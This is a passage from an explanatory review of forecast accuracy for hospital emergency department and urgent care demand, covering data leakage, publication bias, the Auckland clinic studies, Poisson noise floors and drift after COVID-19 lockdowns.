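| 101 | 0.55 | 5.99 | 7.60 | 21% |
| 102 | 0.69 | 5.04 | 8.51 | 41% |
| 103 | 0.81 | 2.86 | 5.24 | 45% |

According to the abstract, XGBoost cut RMSE and MAE by more than 40% at all three sites. At Hospital 101, however, the paper's results show cuts of 21% in RMSE and 18% in MAE. The baselines were also weak: the previous day's count, the training average and a three-day average, none of which accounts for the day of the week.

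A more serious problem is that some of the model's inputs seem to have contained the count it was meant to forecast. The figure captions define one input as "today's value" minus an earlier day's value, so adding the earlier count to that input gives today's count exactly. The captions may just be loosely worded, but the baselines' scores also point to leakage, the use of information that would not have been available when the forecast was due.

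Suppose that the simulated counts vary at random around a fixed level, with variance v and no connection between one day and the next. Forecasting the average gives squared errors of about v, so R² is 0. Forecasting yesterday's count adds yesterday's random variation to today's, which makes 2v and an R² of −1. An average of the previous three days gives v + v/3, and an R² of −0.33. But if the three-day average includes the day being forecast, the error is:

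y − (y + y₁ + y₂)/3 = (2y − y₁ − y₂)/3

Here y is today's count, and y₁ and y₂ are the counts from the two days before. The variance of this error is (4 + 1 + 1)v/9, or two-thirds of v, so R² rises to +0.33.

| Baseline | R² expected with random counts | R² reported for Hospitals 101, 102 and 103 |
|---|---|---|
| Training average | 0 | 0.00, −0.06, −0.01 |
| Previous day | −1 | −1.15, −1.57, −0.58 |
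| Three-day average, excluding today | −0.33 | |
| Three-day average, including today | +0.33 | 0.27, 0.12, 0.36 |

XGBoost's inputs included a three-day average of patient counts. The researchers found that this average and the counts from one and two days earlier were the most influential inputs. If the average included today's count, those three numbers are enough to calculate it. For example, if the average is 100 and the last two days had 90 and 95 patients, today has 115. The reported scores look like those expected from random numbers and an average that includes today's count. With 20 test days per hospital, this is not proof, and only the code could settle the question.

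At least one later paper appears to cite this study's best score without mentioning that the hospital was simulated. In their Florida paper, Huang and colleagues write that XGBoost models in "prior ED forecasting studies" have reached R² values of up to 0.81. That is the score for simulated Hospital 103, and their reference list includes the synthetic study, which has the same first author. On real patients in Florida, XGBoost's R² was 0.52.

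### What goes unpublished

Nobody seems to know how many forecasting models hospitals have tried and abandoned, and reviews can only include those that reached a journal. Silva and colleagues warn that researchers are less likely to publish models that perform poorly, but they don't estimate how much better this makes the published range of accuracy look.

Selection can also happen within a paper. A researcher who tests several models and reports the best score from that same test is reporting some luck as accuracy. Suppose ten models each have a true error of 8%, and a short test moves each score up or down at random, typically by half a percentage point. The best of the ten would show an error of about 7.2% on average. In practice the effect would be smaller, because models tested on the same days have much of their random error in common.

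Porto and Fogliatto end their list of published errors with results for their own best models at five EDs. Their seven-day errors are between 4.6% and 6.8%, lower than most of the earlier entries. But the earlier results come from other hospitals and other years, so the list doesn't show whether their models were better or demand at their hospitals was easier to forecast.

Later papers then repeat favorable results. *Predicting Emergency Department Patient Arrivals at Hospitals Using Machine Learning Techniques* (2026) says that machine-learning models with calendar and event inputs "consistently outperform classical baselines". It supports this claim with two studies in which machine learning performed better. In one of them, by Tuominen and colleagues, two machine-learning models beat statistical benchmarks by 9% and 11%, but they forecast next-day occupancy, not arrivals. There are also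 contrary results. Sas and colleagues describe a study by Whitt and Zhang (2019) in which a relative of SARIMA, with weather and calendar inputs, had an error of 8.4% and beat a neural network.

Some published comparisons end in a tie. In Craiova, Sas and colleagues found errors of 7.46% with SARIMA and 7.56% with Prophet, a difference that was not statistically significant. They note that significance tests are still fairly rare in this field, where researchers often declare a winner from the error figures alone. The Florida paper also reported a tie between SARIMA and the best machine-learning methods. Both papers compared existing methods, so their authors had no new model to promote.

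Outsiders can rarely rerun a study to check its result. Shi and colleagues found that only 5% of the papers they reviewed came with both data and code, and only 8% came with code alone. Patient privacy is a likely reason for withholding data, but it is a weaker reason for withholding code.

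## How did the same models do at two Auckland clinics before and after the pandemic began?

Maddigan and Susnjak ran the same set of models at two urgent care clinics in Auckland, first on three ordinary years and then on 2021, when COVID-19 restrictions were imposed and lifted. This design avoids some of the differences that make published error figures hard to compare. They posted a preprint in May 2022, and the revised version, *Forecasting patient demand at urgent care clinics using explainable machine learning* (Susnjak and Maddigan, 2023), added more results for 2021.

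Shorecare owns both clinics. Smales Farm is open 24 hours and, judging by the published errors, sees roughly 140 patients a day. Northcross opens only after hours and sees about 65. Both are busiest at weekends, when family doctors close, and they take patients diverted from congested EDs at local hospitals.

The researchers wanted forecasts that could support a roster, so each covered 91 days, or 13 weeks. They trained the models on data from 2014 to 2016 and forecast the first quarter of 2017. Then they added that quarter's actual counts to the training data and forecast the next quarter. They repeated this through the end of 2019, producing 12 forecasts for each clinic that covered 1,092 days in total. This rolling-origin test is fairly demanding because it includes every season three times. They made no forecasts for 2020 because lockdowns had closed some clinics for long periods, but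 they used that year's data to train the models that forecast 2021.

### The 23–27% improvement

The clinics forecast demand by taking the count from a year earlier and adding 5% for growth. According to the preprint's abstract, ensembles improved on this by 23% to 27%. Those figures are for Voting, the weighted-average ensemble, which cut the MAE by 27% at Smales Farm and 23% at Northcross. The journal version gives 28% and 25%, although the underlying errors did not change.

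| Forecast, 2017–2019 | MAE at Smales Farm | MAE at Northcross |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's count | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Last year plus 5% (the clinics' method) | 17.7 | 10.9 |
| Weighted mean of past counts | 16.6 | 9.3 |
| CatBoost | 14.4 | 9.3 |
| Random forest | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| Prophet | 13.3 | 8.2 |
| Stacking | 13.1 | 8.0 |
| Voting | 12.8 | 8.2 |

The weighted mean is a tougher baseline that the researchers built themselves. It averages the same five past counts that the models use, from 7 to 1,092 days earlier, with more weight on the recent ones. The journal version prints the weights as 2, 19, 27, 35 and 42, which would favor the oldest count. All five are also numbers in the paper's reference list, so someone probably mistook the weights for citations during typesetting. In a companion paper on seven-day forecasts, Susnjak and Maddigan (2022), in *Forecasting Patient Flows with Pandemic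 Induced Concept Drift using Explainable Machine Learning*, give them as 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the five past days had 130, 125, 140, 120 and 110 patients, the forecast would be:

(5 × 130 + 4 × 125 + 3 × 140 + 2 × 120 + 1 × 110) ÷ 15 = 128

A rule this simple can beat the clinics' method because averaging cancels much of the chance variation in the past counts. For random counts with variance v, copying a single past day gives an error variance of 2v, as with the simulated hospitals. The weighted mean gives:

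v + v × (5² + 4² + 3² + 2² + 1²) ÷ 15² = 1.24v

The typical error is then 21% smaller, since √(1.24 ÷ 2) = 0.79. In Auckland, the weighted mean's MAE was lower than that of last year's plain count by 10% at Smales Farm and 16% at Northcross. These reductions were smaller than 21%, probably because demand was not level and counts from two or three years ago are out of date in a growing clinic.

Voting's MAE was 23% lower than the weighted mean's at Smales Farm (12.8 against 16.6), but only 12% lower at Northcross (8.2 against 9.3, or about one patient a day). At Northcross, CatBoost on its own did no better than the weighted mean, and the random forest did better than the weighted mean by 0.2 patients. More than half of Voting's gain over the clinics' method there could have come from using the weighted mean, which a spreadsheet can calculate.

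The weighted mean doesn't seem to have had an unfair advantage. It requires the count from seven days earlier, which isn't available in the tenth week of a forecast. Its MAPE at Smales Farm was 11.2%, compared with an average of about 9.3% over the same years in the seven-day tests, where that count was always available. So the researchers probably used its own forecasts in place of the real counts once those ran out, as they did with the models. They say they tuned its weights by experiment, but they don't say which data they used.

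The researchers also used the Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether two sets of forecast errors differ by more than chance would explain. Every proposed model's errors differed significantly from those of the clinics' method. The researchers reported no such test against the weighted mean.

### The errors in 2021

The table gives the MAPE in each period. The 2021 scores that appear in both versions of the study match for Smales Farm but not for Northcross.

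| Forecast | Smales Farm, 2017–2019 | Smales Farm, 2021 | Northcross, 2017–2019 | Northcross, 2021 (preprint) | Northcross, 2021 (journal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 8.9% | 12.7% | 12.8% | 25.7% | 18.4% |
| Averaging | 9.0% | 13.8% | 12.8% | 25.9% | 19.4% |
| Stacking | 9.1% | 15.7% | 12.8% | 44.8% | 20.2% |
| Prophet | 9.3% | 12.1% | 13.2% | 28.0% | 20.9% |
| Ridge regression | 9.5% | 16.2% | 13.7% | not given | 17.9% |
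| Random forest | 9.6% | 14.8% | 14.1% | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| CatBoost | 9.9% | 16.0% | 14.3% | 28.7% | 20.6% |
| Weighted mean | 11.2% | 14.5% | 14.1% | not given | 19.4% |
| Last year's count | 12.7% | 18.8% | 17.2% | not given | 20.8% |
| Last year plus 5% | 12.4% | 17.5% | 17.4% | not given | 29.9% |

At Smales Farm, nearly all of the deterioration came in the fourth quarter of 2021. Voting's error was 10.0%, 8.8% and 10.2% in the first three quarters, not far above its 2017–2019 average, and then 21.9% in the fourth. After the Delta variant reached Auckland in August, most local family doctors stopped seeing patients in person. This continued into the fourth quarter, even as restrictions eased, and their patients went to the clinic instead. The models had no input that reflected this change. Susnjak and Maddigan suggest adding the share of practices that are not seeing patients face to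 face. That could help with a forecast for next week, but for a forecast made 13 weeks ahead, the future share would have to be guessed.

Errors at Northcross were higher throughout the year, but the preprint and the journal version give different figures. In the preprint, Voting's error doubled from 12.8% to 25.7%, and Stacking, which had tied for the lowest MAPE there in 2017–2019, reached 44.8%. Stacking's RMSE in the last quarter of 2021 was 50 patients, at a clinic that sees about 65 a day. In the journal version, Voting's error is 18.4% and Stacking's is 20.2%.

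A footnote found only in the journal version may account for the difference, which neither version explains. Where a clinic was closed during 2020, the researchers filled in the missing days with counts from 2019. Northcross was the clinic with periodic partial closures. Without the 2019 counts, a model forecasting 2021 could have treated a closed day as a sign of low demand. Those counts were available on 1 January 2021, so using them was legitimate. But if the researchers decided to do so after seeing the first scores, the new scores no longer come from a blind test.

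### Did the models still beat the clinics' method?

The preprint reports 2021 results for only six models, which don't include the clinics' method or the weighted mean. Its discussion still claims a significant improvement over both the clinics' method and the other baselines. The journal version adds the missing scores and changes the headline result to an improvement of 16% to 30%. Those two figures are Voting's 2021 results, 16% at Smales Farm and 30% at Northcross.

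The 30% depends on a doubtful baseline score. At Northcross in 2021, using last year's count as the forecast gave a MAPE of 20.8%, and adding 5% to that count gave 29.9%. Adding 5% to a forecast can increase its error by at most 5% of that forecast. With an average error of 20.8%, the unadjusted forecast cannot have averaged more than 120.8% of actual arrivals. The extra 5% could therefore raise the MAPE by at most 6.0 percentage points (0.05 × 120.8), to 26.8%, which is below the 29.9% given.

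Either one of the two scores is wrong or the two rules used different past counts, perhaps with the closed days filled in for only one of them. Voting's MAE at Northcross was only 9% lower than that of last year's plain count (12.1 patients against 13.3).

The weighted mean did even better at Northcross, with an MAE of 11.2. Voting's MAE was 8% higher, though it kept a small lead in MAPE, probably because it did better on quiet days, when an error of one patient is a larger percentage. At Smales Farm, Voting still led with an MAE of 19.9 against 21.2 for the weighted mean, but its lead had shrunk from 23% to 6%.

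### Alert levels that nobody could have known

CatBoost and the random forest also seem to have benefited from leakage in 2021. One of their inputs was New Zealand's COVID-19 alert level, which ran from 1 (no limits on gatherings) to 4 (full lockdown). Both versions of the study explain how forecasts replaced patient counts that were not yet known, but neither describes a substitute for future alert levels.

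An example in the journal version suggests that the researchers used the actual alert levels. On Tuesday 9 February 2021, when Auckland was at Level 1, CatBoost forecast 149 patients and 181 came. A week later, when the city was at Level 3, CatBoost forecast 121 and 96 came. In the SHAP analysis, the alert level was the main reason for the lower forecast.

Both days fell in the forecast period that began on 1 January. The New Zealand Cabinet's *COVID-19* (2021), a minute dated 14 February, records the decision to move Auckland to Level 3. Ministers acted on three cases found in the previous 48 hours, so a forecaster at the start of January could not have known the level would change.

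The same problem arose in the third quarter. The whole country moved to Level 4 on 17 August, the day officials identified the first case of the Delta outbreak (Office of the Minister for COVID-19 Response, 2021). This was about halfway through the forecast period.

Using future alert levels as inputs may have had only a modest effect on the scores. Prophet used only past counts and holidays in this study, not alert levels. Its error at Smales Farm in the third quarter was 11.7%, compared with 11.4% for the random forest and 13.5% for CatBoost, and it was the most accurate model at that clinic over the full year. Measuring the effect properly would require rerunning 2021 with the alert level held at its value on the day of each forecast. The 2017–2019 results are unaffected because there were no alert levels then.

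The weighted mean didn't use alert levels either, so its slightly worse result at Smales Farm and its lower MAE at Northcross are more impressive. The clinics' method was at a different disadvantage in 2021 because it added 5% to counts from 2020, a year of lockdowns, which a manager would probably have adjusted for.

### The case for ensembles

Susnjak and Maddigan argue that a combination of different models will do better than any single model on average over many datasets. They chose the three models combined in Voting partly for their individual accuracy and partly because these models work in different ways. The results support their argument, since Voting had the best average rank across the two clinics in both 2017–2019 and 2021.

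Voting's main advantage is that it was rarely far from the best. In 2021 it had the second-lowest MAPE at both clinics. Prophet had the lowest at Smales Farm but came eighth of the ten forecasts in the table at Northcross. Ridge regression, a linear method that keeps its weights small, had the lowest at Northcross but was worse than the weighted mean at Smales Farm. A manager could not have known on 1 January which single model would suit which clinic, and so had good reason to prefer the combination.

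The argument is weaker for ensembles in general, because Stacking, which is also an ensemble, did worse than the weighted mean at both clinics in 2021. Stacking may have learned a way of combining its members in ordinary years that did not suit 2021. In 2017–2019, Voting beat Prophet alone by only half a patient a day at Smales Farm and not at all at Northcross, where the Diebold–Mariano test found no significant difference between them. The researchers may also have picked Voting's members after seeing how each did in the 2017–2019 tests, which would make Voting look slightly more accurate in those years than it was.

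### What two clinics can show

The study shows that a model's advantage can differ greatly between two clinics with the same owner, in the same city and over the same years. Two clinics are too few to show how much the advantage varies among clinics generally, or which of these two is more typical. They are also not independent tests of the pandemic's effect, since the same lockdowns affected both. The 2021 results come from four forecasts per clinic, and one quarter determined most of the outcome at Smales Farm. The study did not test whether a model built for one clinic would work at the other.

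Susnjak and Maddigan acknowledge that results from two clinics in one region may not apply elsewhere, and that their checks may have missed some duplicate or miscategorized records. They also say that hourly forecasts would have been considerably more useful for managing staff, but that their data could not support such forecasts. *Data-Driven Bed Capacity Planning Using Mₜ/Gₜ/∞ Queueing Models* (2025) criticizes forecasting studies, including the Auckland one, because they often leave out how long patients stay and have no clear link to long-term capacity decisions.

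The clinics' data are under a commercial embargo, so other researchers cannot rerun the tests to settle the open questions about the Northcross scores or the alert levels.

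## Why does accuracy differ from one clinic to another?

From 2017 to 2019, the Voting ensemble in Auckland had an average error of 8.9% at Smales Farm and 12.8% at Northcross. Most of that difference arises because Smales Farm sees more than twice as many patients, and chance variation is a smaller share of a larger count. This effect of size also explains much of the spread in published accuracy. Chance variation also sets a minimum average error that no forecast of arrivals can beat for long.

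### The noise floor

If 50,000 people live near a clinic and each independently has a 1-in-500 chance of coming on a given day, the expected number of arrivals, L, is 100. Even a manager who knew this and forecast 100 would usually be wrong, because the number of people who fall ill varies by chance from day to day.

With N people who each have a chance p of coming, the variance of the count is:

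variance = N × p × (1 − p) = L(1 − p) ≈ L

Here 1 − p is 0.998, so the variance is 99.8. Counts like this follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. People's chances don't have to be equal, as long as each chance is small and one person's visit doesn't affect another's. The standard deviation is √L, or 10 patients. For a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the average miss is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation:

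lowest possible MAE ≈ 0.8 × √L

lowest possible percentage error ≈ 100 × 0.8√L ÷ L = 80 ÷ √L

The noise floor is the average error that random variation in arrivals would cause even in a perfect forecast. It is about 0.8 times the square root of average daily arrivals, which comes to 4 patients (16%) at a clinic with 25 arrivals a day, 8 patients (8%) at 100 a day and 16 patients (4%) at 400 a day. Most published errors fall between 3% and 15%, which are the noise floors at about 710 and 28 arrivals a day.

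The floor on forecast error is the same for tomorrow as for a day three months away, because it assumes that the forecaster already knows the expected count. The floor is lower when each total includes more patients. A clinic with 25 patients a day has 175 a week, and the floor for its weekly total is only 6%.

Adding hospitals together has the same effect. Gunaga and Miller analyzed 192,347 children's visits to nine EDs in southeast Michigan from 2017 to 2019. The group averaged about 176 visits a day and each hospital about 20, so the floor is 6% for the combined count and 18% for an average hospital. A forecast of the combined count could look very accurate but be of little use for staffing any one of the nine EDs.

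### How close do published forecasts come?

The floor depends on a site's average number of patients a day during the test, which many papers don't give. Dividing the MAE by the MAPE gives a rough estimate of that average. Voting's 2017–2019 results, as Susnjak and Maddigan report them, give 12.8 ÷ 0.089 = 144 patients a day at Smales Farm and 8.2 ÷ 0.128 = 64 at Northcross. These estimates are probably a little low, because quiet days have more influence on MAPE.

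The Florida ED, in Tampa, sees about 85 patients a day, but the errors Huang and colleagues report imply only 69. The ED may have been less busy in the earlier years of the test, or some very quiet days in 2020 may have inflated the percentage error. The table uses both figures.

St Mary's in London, which Vollmer and colleagues studied, averaged 208 arrivals a day. The errors reported in *Early predicting of hospital admission using machine learning algorithms* imply about 64 admissions a day at an Australian hospital. *Forecasting emergency department arrivals using INGARCH models* (Reboredo, Barba-Queiruga and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 365 arrivals a day in 2019–2020 at a large hospital in Santiago de Compostela, Spain.

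| Site | Patients a day | Noise floor (patients) | Reported MAE | MAE above floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smales Farm | 144 | 9.6 | 12.8 | 33% |
| Northcross | 64 | 6.4 | 8.2 | 28% |
| Tampa | 69–85 | 6.7–7.4 | 9.6 | 30–44% |
| St Mary's | 208 | 11.5 | 14.3 | 24% |
| Australian hospital (admissions) | 64 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 3% |
| Santiago | 365 | 15.3 | 24.5 | 60% |

Northcross had the larger percentage error of the two Auckland clinics, but its forecasts were slightly closer to the floor. Santiago's MAE was about 7% of its average count, tied with St Mary's for the lowest percentage in the table, but its forecasts were the furthest above the floor.

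The Tampa results also look better when compared with this floor. The best model's R² was only 0.52, which, with its RMSE of 12.63, implies that the daily counts had a variance of about 331. If 69 to 85 of that was Poisson noise, even a perfect forecaster would have had an R² of only 0.74 to 0.79. It would have come within five patients on a little under half of all days, compared with a third for the best models. No method could have reduced Tampa's error to the 4.87% that Ming and colleagues reported for their LSTM, because the floor in Tampa is about 9%.

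At the Australian hospital, the best model seems to have had almost no room for improvement. Over two shorter stretches shown in the paper, the same model's MAE was 2.71 and 14.28 admissions. The lower figure is less than half the floor, which can happen by luck over a few days. Luck can't explain an error well below the floor in a long test of ED arrivals, so such a result is a reason to look for leakage.

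### When counts vary more than Poisson

The formula assumes that people come independently and that the forecaster knows the day's expected count, but neither is quite true. Families arrive together, and a bus crash can bring in twenty people at once. If everyone came in pairs, the variance would double and the floor would rise by 41%.

The expected count can also move in ways that nobody can foresee, for instance when a virus spreads faster than usual. If it typically differs from the forecaster's best estimate by a fraction c, the variance becomes L + c²L² and the floor becomes:

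lowest possible percentage error ≈ 80 × √(1/L + c²)

Setting c to 5% barely changes the floor at 25 patients a day, raising it from 16% to 16.5%. At 400 patients a day, the floor rises from 4% to 5.7%, and it never falls below 4%, however large the hospital. Shared causes such as epidemics therefore matter much more to a big hospital's errors than to a small clinic's, which are mostly chance.

Santiago fits this pattern. From 2015 to 2019, its daily counts had a mean of 419 and a variance of 2,017, almost five times the variance of a Poisson distribution with that mean. Some of the variation was predictable because Mondays were much busier than weekends. The variance was still about 2.7 times the mean in the best model of Reboredo and colleagues, which accounts for weekdays, winter, the pandemic and recent arrivals. With an average of 365 patients, that ratio implies an MAE of 0.8 × √(2.7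 × 365) ≈ 25, very close to the 24.5 in the table. The match is partly circular, because the researchers estimated the ratio from the same years.

The model's MAE was already 25.9 on the 2015–2018 data used to fit it, so the pandemic doesn't explain the high error. Better inputs might reduce it. The model had no flag for public holidays, for example, so some of the apparent noise in the Santiago data may be predictable.

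The extra variation hardly affects the forecast itself. A Poisson version of the model, which leaves it out, had an MAE of 24.6. But the extra variation widens the range a manager should plan for. On a day with 365 expected patients, the 95% range is about 328 to 402 under the Poisson assumption and 303 to 427 with the larger variance. In the study, the Poisson version did badly at both extremes.

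### Studies with several hospitals

In *Enhanced forecasting of emergency department patient arrivals*, Porto and Fogliatto used three years of public data from 11 EDs in Australia, the United States and the Netherlands. The EDs averaged between 36 and 268 arrivals a day, so their noise floors range from 13.3% for the smallest to 4.9% for the largest. The abstract gives errors from 14.1% down to 5.03%, almost the same range. Showing that size explains nearly all of the difference in accuracy would require matching each error to its ED. The abstract's range also seems to cover only the nine EDs where XGBoost or a neural network did best, and each seven-day score comes from five test weeks.

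The paper's results section gives a higher maximum MAPE, 21.4%, for XGBoost's seven-day forecasts. The maximum for those forecasts is 7.2% on a symmetric version of the error, which divides by the average of the forecast and the actual count. A few days with very low counts could produce this gap, because MAPE divides by the actual count alone.

Boyle and colleagues (2012) studied 27 hospitals in Queensland. According to Vollmer and colleagues, the study's percentage error for daily admissions was as low as 11%. That would be the noise floor for a hospital with about 53 admissions a day but nearly twice the floor for one with 200, so the figure can't be judged without knowing the size of the hospitals.

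Forecasts for a single hour have much higher error floors relative to the average count. Brossard et al. (2025), in *Predicting emergency department admissions using a machine-learning algorithm*, forecast hourly arrivals at two French hospitals, Mercy and Bel Air, which averaged 7.9 and 7.1 patients an hour. The MAE was 2.63 at Mercy, about a third of the average count, and 2.64 at Bel Air, about 37%. Most of this error was unavoidable, since the floors are about 2.2 and 2.1.

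The two hospitals look equally predictable by that measure, but machine learning helped more at Mercy than at Bel Air. XGBoost cut the error by 34% at Mercy and by 15% at Bel Air, compared with ARIMA, a classical model without a seasonal part. Results from either hospital alone would have been misleading about the other.

Hospital size also affects the accuracy of discharge forecasts. In *Toward Real-Time Discharge Volume Predictions in Multisite Health Care Systems*, Acosta-Perez, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) forecast discharges at two hospitals in one Midwestern system, with 505 and 56 beds. Forecasts made at noon for discharges between noon and 4 p.m. had an error of 11% at the large hospital and 24% at the small one. Forecasts made at 8 a.m. for the same period had errors of 16% and 35%.

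The researchers suggest that forecasts are more accurate at the large hospital because it has more standardized discharge routines and supplies more data. Both may help, but size alone could account for most of the gap. In a related test, the large hospital averaged 20.8 discharges per four-hour period and the small one averaged 5.7, so chance should make the small hospital's percentage error about 1.9 times the large one's. The mean absolute errors were 2.83 patients at the large hospital and 1.44 at the small one, or 14% and 25% of their averages, which is also a ratio of 1.9.

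Both MAEs are legitimately below the Poisson floors of 3.6 and 1.9 patients because the model had the number of patients with a discharge order. Someone with an order is very likely to leave, so the factor 1 − p, which hardly matters for arrivals, makes the variance much smaller. If 12 patients each have a 90% chance of leaving, the expected number of departures is 10.8, but the variance is only 12 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.08, a tenth of the Poisson value.

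### Local causes of demand

Weekly patterns differ from place to place. In Santiago, Mondays are busiest and weekends quietest, while the Auckland clinics are busiest at weekends. Across the 11 EDs in Porto and Fogliatto's study, Monday had the most arrivals (15.0% of the week's total), Sunday was close behind (14.9%) and Wednesday had the fewest (13.8%). Opening hours also matter, since a clinic that opens only after hours, like Northcross, receives no weekday daytime patients.

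Local causes like these reduce accuracy when they change in ways the model's inputs don't reflect, but they don't make a clinic hard to forecast if the pattern repeats.

Mallorca's population, for example, roughly doubles in summer because of tourism, so Crisafulli, del Río Mangada and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands*, tested whether tourist numbers would improve forecasts for the main public hospital. They used random forests with the calendar and the resident population, then added the number of tourists. The symmetric percentage error fell from 9.4% to 9.0% for the morning shift and from 10.8% to 10.3% for the afternoon, but rose from 11.9% to 12.1% at night. They put the difference at fewer than two patients a shift.

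Tourists come at much the same time every year, so the date already gives the model most of the information it would get from tourist numbers. Another reason for the result is that non-residents made up only about 5% of visits, partly because they tend to use private hospitals. Tourist numbers might matter more in a year when tourists didn't come as usual, but the researchers left out the pandemic period, when this could have been tested.

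The evidence on primary care seems contradictory at first. *A multi-granular stacked regression for forecasting long-term demand in Emergency Departments* (James, Wood and Denholm, 2023) models monthly ED attendances in 74 English regions. The researchers measured each input's importance by shuffling its values and recording how far R² fell. The drop was 0.39 for population but only 0.01 for the number of family-doctor appointments. Increasing appointments by 10% in the model made no difference to ED attendances. Yet in Auckland, forecast errors at Smales Farm more than doubled after most local practices stopped seeing patients in person.

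The two findings are compatible. The English data covered 2018 and 2019, when some regions had more appointments than others but no region's family practices suddenly closed, so the model could not learn the effect of such a closure. James and colleagues also warn that the associations they found may not be causal.

Surgery schedules mainly affect beds. Acosta-Perez and colleagues describe how staff hold general beds for patients coming from surgery or intensive care, which leaves ED patients waiting. Two hospitals with identical arrivals could therefore have very different levels of boarding. A model can account for the surgical schedule in advance, as the San Diego model does.

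### Moving a model or refitting it

Using a fitted model unchanged at a new hospital is much riskier than refitting the same type of model to local data. A model fitted in Santiago would wrongly forecast quiet weekends in Auckland. Rescaling its forecasts to a smaller clinic wouldn't correct that error, but refitting would, because the model only specifies the weekday as an input and its effect is estimated from local data.

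The French study and the study of 11 EDs both tested models refitted to each site. Porto and Fogliatto also let the choice of inputs differ from one ED to the next. They say that other EDs can readily apply their findings. That is reasonable for the method, since they published their code and used public data, but it doesn't mean that another ED will get a 5% error. Brossard et al. built a separate model for each hospital and say only that they hope their method will extend to others. Huang and colleagues state that they did not validate their models outside the Tampa ED.

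A third option is to train one model on many hospitals, which should help most with rare days. At a clinic with 25 patients a day, a single Christmas count has a chance error of about 20%, and averaging three years of records reduces it to about 12%. Averaging three years from 50 similar clinics would reduce it to below 2%, if Christmas affected them all alike. Combining hospitals helps less with ordinary Mondays, because one clinic already records 52 of them a year.

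The model of the 74 English regions shows how pooling can fail. Its 3% error appears to be for the average across all regions, where individual errors partly cancel. The predictions were clearly off for two regions with very low scores for health and living conditions. A random forest can't predict outside the range of its training data, and the part of the model that dealt with population health had only 145 data points. James and colleagues recommend retraining the model on local data before using it locally. Their cross-validation split the data by individual region and month, so a region in the test data would usually have had other months in the training data. It therefore didn't test how accurate the model would be for a region that was not in the training data.

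Acosta-Perez and colleagues compared pooled and local models. A single random forest that forecast discharges at both hospitals had MAEs of 2.85 and 1.49 patients, while separate models that used only each hospital's own data had MAEs of 2.85 and 1.46. Adding the other hospital's data to the separate models made no significant difference, perhaps because the two hospitals' discharge orders rise and fall together. This is a weak test of pooling because it covered only two hospitals and neither was short of data. *Distributionally Robust Hospital Capacity Expansion Planning under Stochastic and Correlated Patient Demand* (2024) extends pooling to a network of hospitals, using a neural network to forecast occupancy for planning new capacity.

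Using a foundation model is the extreme case of moving a trained model to a new clinic, since most of its training data has nothing to do with hospitals. *Daily Emergency Call Volume Forecasting using Univariate and Multivariate TimeGPT* (2026) notes that researchers have applied one foundation model, TimeGPT, to hospital arrivals, and tests it on emergency calls against SARIMA-type models, XGBoost and neural networks. Such a model may be able to infer the local weekday pattern from recent counts, but not the effects of causes outside the series, which is probably why local inputs helped TimesFM so much in San Diego.

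## How does accuracy change over time?

An unchanged model can lose accuracy because it keeps applying the patterns in its training data after demand has changed. Researchers call this change drift and distinguish two forms. Covariate drift is a change in which patients come, such as an older population or fewer people with minor injuries. Concept drift is a change in how the inputs relate to demand, such as when patients of the same age and urgency become more likely to need a bed. A model that uses age as an input can often handle an older population, but not a change in how age relates to demand.

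### Ordinary variation, trends and breaks

Some variation in accuracy is normal. In Auckland, the Voting ensemble's seven-day forecasts for Northcross had an error of 11.5% in 2017, 12.6% in 2018 and 10.1% in 2019. A rise of one or two percentage points at a small clinic is therefore weak evidence of drift. Patient demand can also vary widely by season. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* that the emergency department at Perth Children's Hospital in Australia averaged 214 patients a day in August and 161 in January. A model trained on several years of data can learn this seasonal pattern.

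Slow trends are easier to miss. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) also studied a general hospital in Perth. Over six years, the average age of its ED patients rose by 1.7 years and triage nurses rated them slightly more urgent, changes that would not stand out in a single month.

A break is a sudden change, such as a lockdown or Auckland's family doctors deciding to stop seeing patients in person. A change in record-keeping can look the same in the data. At the Perth general hospital, the researchers counted patients transferred to other hospitals as admissions. If a hospital began counting them as discharges instead, its recorded admissions would fall suddenly even if its patients stayed the same.

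### A 30% fall overnight

Suppose a clinic sees 100 patients every day, with no random or day-of-week variation. A lockdown cuts this to 70 for eight weeks, and then demand returns to 100. One model uses the count from 52 weeks earlier as its forecast, another uses last week's count, and a third averages the two.

| Period | Actual | Last year's count | Last week's count | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
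| Week 1 of lockdown | 70 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weeks 2–8 | 70 | 100 | 70 | 85 |
| Week 9 (demand returns) | 100 | 100 | 70 | 85 |
| Weeks 10–52 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weeks 53–60 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 85 |

A forecast that repeats last week's count is wrong for two weeks, while one that repeats the count from the same week last year is wrong for 16. Eight of those 16 weeks come a year after the lockdown, when the forecast repeats the lockdown's low counts although demand has recovered. These later errors may do more harm, because the clinic would have staff for 70 patients when 100 come. If demand had stayed at 70 permanently, the forecast based on last year's count would have been wrong for a full year, and the one based on last week's count for only one week.

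The weighted mean that Susnjak and Maddigan used as a baseline has a weaker echo. The year-old count gets 3 of the 15 units of weight. In weeks 55 to 60, when its other four counts are all 100, its forecast is:

(3 × 70 + 12 × 100) ÷ 15 = 94

The Auckland clinics' own method, which adds 5% to the previous year's count, seems to have had a similar problem. At Smales Farm, its error rose from 11.7% in 2019 to 29.9% in 2020 and was still 17.5% in 2021, although 2021 also had lockdowns.

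### Five weeks to adjust

Duarte, Walshaw and Ramesh (2021), in *A comparison of time-series predictions for healthcare emergency department indicators*, tested three models on hourly data from an emergency department in Kent, England, from January to October 2020. The models forecast a week ahead using counts from the same hour and weekday in the previous eight weeks. After England locked down in March, ARIMA and Prophet forecast too many patients for about five weeks.

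The eight-week history probably explains much of the delay. Five weeks after a fall from 100 patients to 70, a plain eight-week average would still forecast 81, because three of the eight weeks predate the fall. Patient numbers also began to rise back toward the forecasts in May.

The third model, a general regression neural network, adjusted much faster. Its forecast is a weighted average of past outcomes, with the most weight on periods that resemble the present. Duarte and colleagues call its adjustment to the change in arrivals almost instantaneous, which can't be literally true because the model's newest input was a week old. However, arrivals may have started falling before the formal lockdown.

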